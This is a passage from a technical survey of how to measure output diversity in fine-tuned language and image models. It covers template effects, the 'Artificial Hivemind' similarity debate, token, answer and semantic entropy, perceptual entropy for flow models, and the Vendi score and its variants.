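In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) isolated the template's effect by giving five fine-tuned models the same tasks with and without it, at the same sampling settings. By their measures, the answers were less diverse with the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from one dataset, the mean embedding distance was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. When they requested 1,024 random news headlines, the plain prompt produced headlines about sport, health and politics, among other topics, but almost all the headlines from the templated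 prompt were about science.

Yun and colleagues also tried intermediate formats. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even with plain labels for the user and the assistant, diversity was still well below that of the bare instruction.

Some of the extra variety without the template may be unwelcome, because a chat model given text in an unfamiliar format may produce off-task answers, and diversity scores do not separate good answers from bad ones. Still, the effect is large enough to distort a comparison with a base model. Running the tuned model with and without the template shows how much of the difference comes from the format. Comparing an SFT checkpoint with the DPO model trained from it largely avoids the problem, because both were trained on the same template.

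### Guidance and seeds for images

Image generators have a setting that works somewhat like temperature. At each denoising step, most of them make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combine the two:

combined = without + w · (with − without)

At a guidance strength of w = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's contribution. Strong guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely but also makes them more alike, so a tuned model at w = 7 and a reference model at w = 3 would differ in variety even if training had changed nothing. Both models should use the same w, number of denoising steps, sampling algorithm and resolution.

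The seed is the number from which the software generates the starting noise. Both checkpoints should use the same list of seeds, so that each tuned image has a counterpart made from the same noise. To measure within-prompt diversity, every image of a prompt needs its own seed. To measure across-prompt diversity, the seeds should also differ between prompts, because images that start from the same noise can share a layout even when their subjects differ.

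### What Jiang and colleagues measured

The similarity score that results from these choices is hard to interpret, as Jiang and colleagues' study of Infinity-Chat shows. They collected answers from more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For each model and prompt, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations.

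Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if the models were fully distinct. Jiang and colleagues named the pattern the "Artificial Hivemind".

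All of these were finished models, and the study did not compare them with their earlier checkpoints, so it gives evidence about whether current models are repetitive but not about whether preference fine-tuning made them so. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

To show that 0.8 is high, they gave the similarity of randomly paired answers from the whole collection, which was always between 0.1 and 0.2.

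### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that comparison and found a median of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, which share no topic, vocabulary or format. Answers that address the same prompt will be more alike than that, however original they are.

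A fairer comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs in responses from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and paired answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers per prompt and label the main idea of each.

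| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different embedding groups | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same prompt. The lowest average Jiang and colleagues found between two models was 0.71, which is about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

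Both ways of finding different ideas have flaws. The groups come from the same embeddings as the similarity scores, which is circular. The first grouping method also failed for 34 of the 50 prompts, so Schaeffer and colleagues used another that always made five groups. The labels avoid the circularity but cover few prompts, and labels that are too fine would split one idea into two and raise the figure. The groups and the labels give figures that differ by only 0.02, which is somewhat reassuring.

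Similarity also varies widely between prompts, which the medians don't show. In the grouped data, the typical similarity of answers with different ideas was 0.26 for one prompt and 0.90 for another, so no single threshold can suit both. Even within a prompt, cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. It ranks a same-idea pair above a different-idea pair about 73% of the time.

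### The effect that remains

Some convergence remains under this stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that two to three times as many pairs score above 0.8. They compare their own figures of 20% and 32% with Jiang and colleagues' 61.2%, which is for answers drawn with min-p sampling, a method intended to increase variety.

That ratio is uncertain because it is unclear what the 61.2% counts. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs, but they say they used the same set-up as for their main result, which counts prompts by their average similarity. If the 61.2% also counts prompts, the ratio compares averages with individual pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues' per-prompt figures allow a closer comparison. The typical similarity of answers with different ideas exceeded 0.8 for 22% of prompts in the grouped data and 7% in the labelled data, while average similarity exceeded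 0.8 for 79% of prompts in Jiang and colleagues' main result. The models and prompts do not match exactly, but a clear gap remains.

The gap could arise even if models repeat themselves no more than people do. Any natural collection of answers includes some that share an idea, and those pairs raise its similarity above that of pairs chosen to express different ideas. Suppose that 40% of pairs of human answers shared an idea, that 70% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, and that 20% of the other pairs did. Then 40% of all human pairs would exceed 0.8, twice the rate for pairs with different ideas, so ordinary human writing could produce a ratio of two.

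Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the 50 answers, which came from eight models. A random draw of 50 answers from the pool would include about 22 of the 25 models. The actual number, eight, is between one and 22, and nobody has measured how many writers would appear if 25 people had supplied the answers instead.

### Counting the metaphors

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the prompt for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

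A two-dimensional plot of embeddings discards most of their variation. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, the two plotted dimensions held only 18% to 19% of it. Counting clusters in embeddings is evidently a poor way to count ideas, since clustering in more dimensions gave from 4 to 44 clusters at the main settings, depending on the method, and two at a few coarse settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compares time to. It read 750 new answers from 15 recent models and 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models. In the first and third columns, an answer counts once for each comparison it contains, so the shares overlap.

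| Time is compared to | New answers (750) | New answers with one metaphor (617) | Original answers (2,150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.2 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

As a check, a separate run of the labelling model, without access to the earlier labels, identified the main comparison in 100 answers from each set. Its labels matched the recorded ones for all 100 new answers and 96 of the original ones.

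The weaver is rare in both sets, so the answers do not form two clusters. But if anything, this correction makes the models look more repetitive. Two equally common metaphors would give an effective number of 2, and the effective number for the new answers with a single metaphor is slightly below that.

The table also shows why studies need to control for format. Five of the fifteen recent models often replied with a menu of several metaphors for the user to choose from. Removing 132 such answers, along with one that made no clear claim about time, cut the effective number from 6.2 to 1.9. In the original set, one model wrote long brainstorming lists, and removing that model cuts the effective number from 7.1 to about 2. Users may well value a menu, but its variety is within one answer, so a study of variety between answers should count it separately.

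### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper. It now describes the similarity of unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". It also now describes the time metaphors as forming two visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional plot. An earlier version called for solutions at the training level. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this, partly because rewording the prompt also raised measured diversity. The revised paper presents training as one part of a broader approach that includes changes to sampling.

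The measurements, including the 79% and the range of 0.71 to 0.82, remain, as does the conclusion that models converge. The two papers now disagree less than their titles suggest. They agree that the scores are high and that the unrelated pairs do not show how high they should be, but differ on whether the scores are enough to establish a hivemind.

### What a sound baseline contains

Two reference points help in interpreting any embedding score. One is the typical similarity between answers to the same prompt that share an idea, and the other is the typical similarity between answers that do not. Suppose these are 0.87 and 0.71 for some prompt, and preference fine-tuning raises the average similarity from 0.75 to 0.80. This seemingly small rise means that the share of pairs with the same idea has gone from 25% to about 56%. This method can compare two checkpoints without human data, provided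 the fine-tuning has not changed the style or length of the answers enough to shift the reference points.

Researchers should check that the measure matches human judgments of similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues propose collecting these judgments on sets of answers to the same prompts, testing several measures against them and using the results to set the threshold. Jain and colleagues did something like this on a small scale, and their best measure was a language model acting as judge. Schaeffer and colleagues distrust such judges for rating similarity because they are biased towards text that resembles their own and their ratings change with the wording of the request. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it safer to have a model name the idea in each answer, since a reader can check the label against the text.

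To claim that models are less varied than people, a researcher also needs human answers to the same prompts, in the same language and at a similar length. The metaphor "time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, and many people might offer it too. If 85% of them did, the models' preference for it would match human writing. Jiang and colleagues' concern about human creativity depends on models being less varied than the people who use them, which neither paper measured.

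If the question is what happens when many users ask a model the same thing, one answer from each of 50 people is a better human baseline than 50 answers from one person. A model draws each of its 50 answers without seeing the other 49, whereas a person who writes 50 metaphors will avoid repeating the last one. The baseline also depends on who the people are, because poets and office workers would set different standards.

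Human-written answers have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they paid people online to respond to three prompts, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Such contamination would make the human baseline resemble model output and hide the difference it was meant to reveal. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend attention checks and ways of verifying where a text came from. Supervised writing sessions would be more secure, but slow and expensive for hundreds of prompts.

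Text written before chatbots became common avoids the problem. The 2018 dataset WritingPrompts contains stories that Reddit users wrote from one another's prompts, and survey archives contain people's answers to many opinion questions. But older text rarely matches what people now ask chatbots to do, and the models may have been pretrained on it.

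## Measuring entropy and knowing when it misleads

Once each answer has a label, as in the count of time metaphors, a single number can summarise how widely a model spreads its answers. The usual choice is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Entropy is zero when a model always gives the same answer, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when K answers are equally common. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

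Taking the exponential, e^H, turns entropy into an effective number of answers. Suppose a prompt has four acceptable answers:

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| After tuning | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0.41 | 1.5 |

The tuned model can still give all four answers, but its output is only about as varied as if it chose among one and a half equally common answers. Entropy fell by 68% and the effective number by 58%, so a percentage drop means little unless the paper specifies the measure. Some papers use a different effective number, 1/Σpᵢ², which gives rare answers less weight and here falls from 3.3 to 1.2.

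### Tokens, whole responses and meanings

Token-level entropy is the easiest kind to compute because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to labelled answers. At each position in a sampled response, the researcher applies the entropy formula to the model's probabilities for the next token, then averages over positions and responses. This requires all of those probabilities, but commercial services often return only the highest few.

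The entropy of whole responses counts every distinct string as a separate answer. There are too many strings to list, but by the chain rule for entropy, summing the token entropies in each sampled response and averaging the sums gives an unbiased estimate. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) divides the entropy by the response length and takes the exponential to get the "branching factor", an effective number of next tokens per position.

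For long responses they use a substitute that takes less computation, the negative log-probability of the tokens drawn. They warn that averaging this quantity over few samples underestimates entropy, because rare tokens seldom turn up. But their formula for long responses is the same average, which they defend with a theorem that the average and the entropy converge as responses get longer.

Yang and colleagues found that, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, base models usually had two to five times the branching factor of their fine-tuned versions. At the start of a response, the gap could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. The gap depends heavily on the task and settings, though. On science questions at temperature 0.6, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31, and its fine-tuned version had 1.28. The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, so longer responses can score lower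 just because they are longer. Comparing models over the same number of tokens avoids this problem.

With a branching factor of only 1.2 per token, a 100-token response has an effective number of about 83 million possible strings, many of which may differ only in wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a measure that ignores wording. The method samples several answers, groups two together if each implies the other, and computes the entropy over the groups.

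Measuring entropy over strings instead of meanings can reverse a result. Suppose that before tuning, a model compares time to a river in half of its answers and to a thief in the other half, with one fixed wording for each. After tuning, it chooses the river 90% of the time, and the river comparison now has four equally common wordings. The effective number of strings rises from 2.0 to 4.8, while the effective number of meanings falls from 2.0 to 1.4.

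Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found a similar reversal in models trained with RLVR. They drew 32 responses per mathematics question and measured both token entropy and the entropy of the final answers:

| Trained model | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
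| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

In both models, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell. In other models both fell, so the direction of change in token entropy does not reliably predict the direction of change in answer entropy. Some of the fall in answer entropy is welcome, because these questions have one correct answer and the measure also counts wrong and incomplete answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports both measures across mathematics benchmarks. One model had lower token entropy on one benchmark than on another (0.065 versus 0.087) but higher answer entropy (4.9 versus 1.6).

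### Estimating semantic entropy

A group's probability can be estimated from the model's probabilities for the answers in it or, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes, from the share of sampled answers that fall into it. The second method also works for commercial models because it needs only the text of the answers.

The original estimator, from *Semantic Uncertainty*, wrongly gives each group equal weight when it averages −ln p over the groups. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that equal weights would be correct only if the method drew groups in proportion to their probability, which it does not. In the river and thief example, the equal-weight average after tuning is 1.20, which gives an effective number of 3.3 meanings when only two exist. Weighting each group by its probability gives the correct effective number,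 1.4.

Entropy estimates from counts also tend to be too low when samples are few, by roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K answers and n samples. For the untuned model in the four-answer example, using 16 samples would lower the estimated effective number of answers from 3.6 to about 3.3.

Grouping adds its own error. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groups with a human rater's, and grouping by mutual implication had a pairwise agreement with the rater of 0.80 to 0.89. Grouping also treats outputs in different groups as entirely different. If "time is a river" and "time is a stream" land in separate groups, they count as no more alike than "time is a river" and "time is a thief". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes an alternative that computes entropy from a matrix of graded similarities,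 as the Vendi score does.

### Constant entropy in image models

For flow-based image models, the easiest entropy to compute contains no information about diversity. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that the entropy of each denoising step stays constant during reinforcement learning, no matter how similar the images become.

At each step, the model computes a mean μ from the current noisy image xₜ, and the software adds Gaussian noise:

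xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + sₜ · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and sₜ is its size. A noise schedule fixes sₜ in advance, so training changes only μ. For an image representation with d dimensions, the entropy of the step is

Hₜ = (d/2) · ln(2πe · sₜ²)

The mean does not appear in this formula because moving a Gaussian does not change its spread. The entropy of the whole path from noise to image is the entropy of the starting noise plus the entropy of each step, so it is also constant.

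A one-dimensional example shows how the images can converge anyway. The starting noise x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, and a single step produces the "image" x₀ = a · x₁ + 0.1 · ε. When a = 1, the images have a standard deviation of about 1. If training lowers a to 0.1, their standard deviation drops to 0.14, but the noise added in the step still has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its entropy is unchanged. The path entropy is also unchanged, because each image could now have come from a much wider range of starting noise.

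Tan and colleagues blame the convergence on reverse KL, which they see as driving the model towards a single peak. They show that the policy gradient is the gradient of

−KL(p ‖ p_A) + KL(p ‖ p_old)

where p_old is the model that generated the images and p_A is the same model reweighted towards images with above-average scores. But these two terms add up to the average score advantage minus a constant. The identity therefore shows that the update contains no reward for variety, which permits collapse, but it does not show that reverse KL causes it. They also call the second term a regularizer, although its positive sign favours moving away from the old model.

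### Perceptual entropy

As a replacement, Tan and colleagues propose perceptual entropy. They take the noisy image after a step and the mean that the old model predicted for it, decode both into pixels, and pass both through an image encoder. With φ for the decoding and encoding together, perceptual entropy is the average of

‖φ(xₜ₋₁) − φ(μ_old)‖² / (2sₜ²)

plus a constant that depends on the noise schedule. It is high when the added noise changes features that the encoder detects.

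This measure is not strictly an entropy, because the formula does not account for how φ stretches or compresses the space. If φ returned its input unchanged, the distance would be just the added noise, and the measure would be constant again. It varies only because the encoder is more sensitive to noise around some images than around others. It is therefore better suited as a training signal than as a measure of how much finished images differ.

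Tan and colleagues measured the finished images separately, with 100 images for each of 85 prompts. They trained FLUX.dev, an open image model, with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, and used the preference model PickScore as the reward. The two diversity columns use features from DINO, a general-purpose image encoder:

| Model | PickScore | Feature distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
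| FLUX.dev before tuning | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With a bonus for step entropy | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With a bonus for perceptual entropy | 0.239 | 0.69 | 4.52 |

The bonus for step entropy did not preserve diversity, as expected, because step entropy is constant. The bonus for perceptual entropy preserved most of the diversity and lowered PickScore only slightly. That version used PickScore's encoder in training, so the DINO figures are a reasonably independent check.

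Adding perceptual entropy directly to the reward, at the larger of two reported weights, raised the feature distance to 0.78, higher than the untuned model's, with a PickScore of 0.235. In a blind comparison with plain Flow-GRPO, 20 volunteers made 100 judgments and rated this method's images more diverse in 82% of the judgments. On quality, they preferred this method's images in 38% and Flow-GRPO's in 43%.

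The headline "overall" score rises from 0.245 with step entropy to 0.427 with perceptual entropy, but it is harder to interpret. It averages quality and diversity after rescaling each measure to its range among the models in the table, so the untuned FLUX.dev scores 0.195 in one table and 0.285 in another, although its images are the same.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A language model's sampled answers can have near-zero entropy even when the model can state a much wider distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one outcome per call. They made 200 calls per target at temperature 1. Every call for the 70/30 target returned A, and every call returned B when they swapped the percentages, so the model was responding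 to the instruction. Across the six targets that required more than one answer, the most common answer made up 94% to 100% of calls.

They then asked the same model to describe the distribution itself, as probabilities or as a list of 20 examples. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Across five targets, the average distance was 0.52 for single draws and 0.03 for descriptions.

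The prompt had already stated the distribution, so that contrast is less impressive than it looks. A test on 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. When GPT-4o answered as 100 personas, its pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real results, compared with 0.22 when a single prompt asked it for the distribution of opinion.

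Jang and colleagues also ran each of 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times. The answer never changed in 57 of them. The average entropy was 0.145 nats, or effectively about 1.2 answers out of five. Each persona specified only six attributes, such as age and party, and people who share those attributes often disagree, so a persona's answers should vary even though a single real person might repeat the same one.

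Entropy computed from a description can therefore overstate the variety that users receive. If a model describes a 70/30 split but gives the same answer 200 times, the description has an effective number of 1.8 and the answers have an effective number of 1. Descriptions are also an unreliable substitute for human data. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. Each model's most likely choices settled quickly when the question was repeated, but Llama models of different sizes gave the same top five less than 13% of the time.

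### Why a higher temperature does not fix it

Logits are the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities, and the gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. A 70/30 split requires a gap of 0.85 nats. GPT-4o's gap on that target was 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Across targets, the gaps ranged from 3.75 to more than 16.

Temperature divides the gap between the two answers, so a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17. The interface allows at most 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,600 to one. Even without that limit, a token 30 nats behind the leader would have 17% of the leader's weight at a temperature of 17, and thousands of irrelevant tokens could together outweigh both answers. The right temperature also depends on the target, since a 50/30/20 split with a gap of 3.75 would need about 7. On a subset of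 13 survey questions, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the distance from the real results only from 0.479 to 0.463.

The paper's "cannot" is too strong for some newer models. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls when the target was a 70/30 split, and in 46% when the target was an even choice among five numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, gave one answer at least 95% of the time on every target.

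Base models also missed the targets, but by less. Across three model families, their average distance was 0.19 to 0.20, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for tuned models. Because the prompt formats differed, Jang and colleagues also held the format fixed and added increasing proportions of the weight changes from OLMo-2's SFT stage to its base model. The distance rose from 0.24 with none of the change to 0.32 with all of it, so this failure can grow before preference fine-tuning begins. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, uses the better description.

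### When to report entropy

Entropy works best when answers fall into clear categories, such as survey options, names or the main metaphor in a sentence. The effective number, which is the exponential of entropy, is easier to interpret than entropy in nats, but its average across prompts depends on whether the exponential is taken before or after averaging. If one prompt has an effective number of 1 and another has 9, their mean is 5, but averaging the entropies first and then taking the exponential gives 3.

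Entropy also doesn't depend on which answers a model gives. A model that switches from 90% A and 10% B to 10% A and 90% B keeps the same entropy, so readers also need the most common answers, their shares, and the share of all answers that are correct or acceptable. For semantic entropy, they also need the number of samples, the rule for grouping answers, and how well that rule agrees with human judgments.

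Token entropy is useful for monitoring a training run, where a sudden fall can be a sign of trouble. But measuring how varied a model's answers are requires answer-level entropy or another measure of the finished text. Step entropy is not worth reporting as a measure of diversity for flow models with a fixed noise schedule. Images and stories rarely fall into clear categories, so a measure based on graded similarity between finished outputs usually works better for them.

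## Computing the Vendi score

The Vendi score converts graded similarities between outputs into an effective number of outputs. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapts the idea from ecology, where the exponential of entropy gives the effective number of species in a population. Ecologists have to sort organisms into species before they can calculate this number, whereas the Vendi score requires only a measure of how similar each pair of outputs is.

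### The calculation

For n outputs, the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a similarity function, such as cosine similarity between embeddings, that gives 1 for identical outputs.
2. Put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n matrix, with 1s on the diagonal.
3. Divide the matrix by n.
4. Find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. They add up to 1 and, for cosine similarity and other valid choices, none is negative.
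5. Treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

With cosine similarity, each output is represented by a vector of length 1, and each eigenvalue is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the largest share that any direction can have. The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical, because all the squared length then lies along one direction, and it rises to n if every pair of the n outputs has a similarity of 0, because the squared length is then divided equally among n directions.

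*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) proves that when outputs fall into groups, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the outputs. The Vendi score then equals the effective number of groups calculated from the ordinary entropy of those shares.

The three sentences about time from the embedding example (a river, a stream, a thief) have eigenvalues of 0.86, 0.14 and 0, which gives a score of 1.5. Replacing the thief sentence with a second copy of the river sentence lowers the score to 1.1.

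### What the average distance misses

Mean pairwise distance is computed from the same matrix but does not depend on which outputs are similar to each other. Suppose one set of 16 outputs consists of four unrelated answers, each repeated four times. In another set, all 16 outputs differ and every pair has a similarity of 0.2. The mean distance is 0.8 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 4 for the first and 13.4 for the second.

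Friedman and Dieng compared models that generate molecules. Mean distance ranked a hidden Markov model among the most diverse, although its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The Vendi score ranked it the least diverse.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items. The collections differed in the number of topics, how evenly the items covered them, and how far apart the topics were. Su and colleagues checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, which computes entropy on a graph of the embeddings. They advise against mean pairwise distance and recommend the Vendi score as the second choice for general use. Sixteen answers to one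 prompt are a much smaller and more uniform collection than theirs, so the measures may not rank in exactly the same order there.

### Sixteen outputs and the similarity floor

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a prompt and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8. The similarity matrix divided by 16 has one eigenvalue of (1 + 15 × 0.8)/16 = 0.8125 and fifteen of (1 − 0.8)/16 = 0.0125. Their entropy is 0.99, so the Vendi score is e^0.99, or about 2.7. If every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is about 3.9.

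Neither figure is a count of ideas. Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, so 16 answers with 16 different ideas could score only 3.9. This similarity floor compresses the whole scale. At the reference points from the earlier example (0.87 for answers that share an idea, 0.71 for answers that do not), the scores are:

| Content of the 16 answers | Vendi score |
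|---|---|
| One idea, in different words | 2.0 |
| Two ideas, eight answers each | 2.6 |
| Sixteen ideas | 3.7 |

A fall in the Vendi score from 3.5 to 2.6 after preference fine-tuning would be a 26% loss, but it would cover about half of the available range, because the score could hardly have gone above 3.7 or below 2.0 without verbatim repetition. Scoring sets of known content with the same encoder, as in this table, helps readers interpret the result.

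### Order 2 and other orders

Pasarkar and Dieng generalise the score to a family with an order q:

Vendi_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The ordinary Vendi score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. The score never rises as q increases, because higher orders give small eigenvalues less weight. At infinite order, the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

The Vendi score of order 2 is the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) score, which Jalali, Li and Farnia (2023) proposed in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions* for counting the modes of a distribution. It equals 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all n² pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself, so computing it requires no eigenvalues. Averaging over pairs also gives more weight to common outputs. If an answer makes up 90% of the outputs, 81% of the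 pairs consist of two outputs with that answer, compared with only 0.01% for an answer that makes up 1%. Some papers use "RKE" for this effective number and others for its logarithm, so readers need to check which one a table reports.

The order makes a large difference for the 16 answers:

| Order | Every pair at 0.8 | Every pair at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| 1 (ordinary Vendi) | 2.7 | 3.9 |
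| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Infinite | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to detect rare items, and infinite order to detect duplicates. The low orders are a poor fit for answers to a single prompt because, at order 0.1, the fifteen tiny eigenvalues dominate and small differences in wording look like 14 distinct answers. Reporting the scores at orders 1 and 2 together is more informative. If the order 2 score holds steady while the order 1 score falls, the model has probably lost rare answers or variety of wording rather than its main alternatives.

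### Encoder, kernel and bandwidth

The encoder determines which differences the score can detect. When Su and colleagues used an encoder trained to represent writing style, their measures could not detect differences in topic. For images, *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) uses an encoder called SSCD, whose features change with content and composition but not with brightness or colour. Scores computed from raw pixels instead depend mostly on brightness and colour. Friedman and Dieng found that these scores were high for photographs of aquarium fish, which vary in both, and low for photographs of cockroaches, which tend to appear on similar plain backgrounds.

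Measures of word overlap give unrelated texts low similarity scores, but they count rewording as diversity. When Friedman and Dieng used one on sets of five captions that different people had written for the same photograph, the average Vendi score was 4.88 out of a possible 5.

The choice of encoder seems to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares ways of generating ideas under five text encoders, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the main encoder. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) ranks models in the same order using embeddings and word frequencies, but the word-frequency scores were higher.

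A kernel is a similarity function that produces no negative eigenvalues, such as cosine similarity. The main alternative is the Gaussian kernel, e^(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the distance between two embeddings and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For the 16 answers with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the Gaussian kernel gives a Vendi score of 2.5 at σ = 1, 8.1 at σ = 0.5 and 15.0 at σ = 0.3. A researcher could therefore get almost any score by changing the bandwidth.

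Jalali, Li and Farnia show that the order-2 Vendi score with a Gaussian kernel recovers the number of equally common clusters if the bandwidth is much wider than each cluster but much narrower than the gaps between them. Answers to the same prompt rarely meet that condition. With cosine similarities of 0.87 between answers that share an idea and 0.71 between answers that don't, a bandwidth narrow enough to reduce the kernel similarity between ideas to 0.21 also reduces the kernel similarity within an idea to 0.50.

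Published Vendi scores computed with different kernels are not comparable. *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a score of 1.53 for 300 images of "A creative architecture", using an exponential kernel on features from an image classifier. In Tan and colleagues' tests, untuned FLUX.dev scored 5.14 with a third as many images per prompt. The models and prompts also differ, so we cannot tell from these figures which model's images are more varied.

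### Growth with sample size

The Vendi score tends to rise as the sample grows, even when the model stays the same. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the scores are:

| Outputs | Vendi | Vendi rescaled to 0–1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 0.11 | 1.51 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.03 | 1.55 |

The third column rescales the score as (score − 1)/(n − 1), a formula that *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) applies to 100 outputs per prompt. Rescaling is harmless when the sample size n is fixed, but it does not make samples of different sizes comparable. In this table, the rescaled score falls as the sample grows, even though the raw score rises.

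Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) proved in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as independent samples are added. A finite sample therefore tends to understate a model's diversity, just as it tends to understate ordinary entropy. They compared image generators with real data at equal sample sizes, averaging over five random subsets of each size. The real images scored higher at every size.

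Equal sample sizes make a comparison fair but do not remove the bias, which is larger for the more varied model. Suppose a reference model's outputs are spread evenly across 100 unrelated ideas and the tuned model's across 10. With 16 outputs from each, the typical scores are about 14.5 and 7.2. The tuned model has lost 90% of the ideas, but the measured loss is only about 50%. Drawing more outputs per prompt would bring the estimate closer to the true loss.

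Text length also has to be controlled. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies long conversations between language models by cutting the transcripts into blocks with equal numbers of tokens and averaging the score over 200 random draws. The rescaled score fell from 0.716 early in the conversations to 0.696 late in them. If the blocks were unequal, a change in message length could easily cause a difference that small.

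### Computing cost and the truncated score

Finding the eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the sample makes the calculation take about eight times as long. It still takes very little time for 16 or 50 outputs. For large samples with cosine similarity, Friedman and Dieng instead use a d-by-d matrix built from the embeddings, where d is the number of embedding dimensions. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the time grows only in proportion to n.

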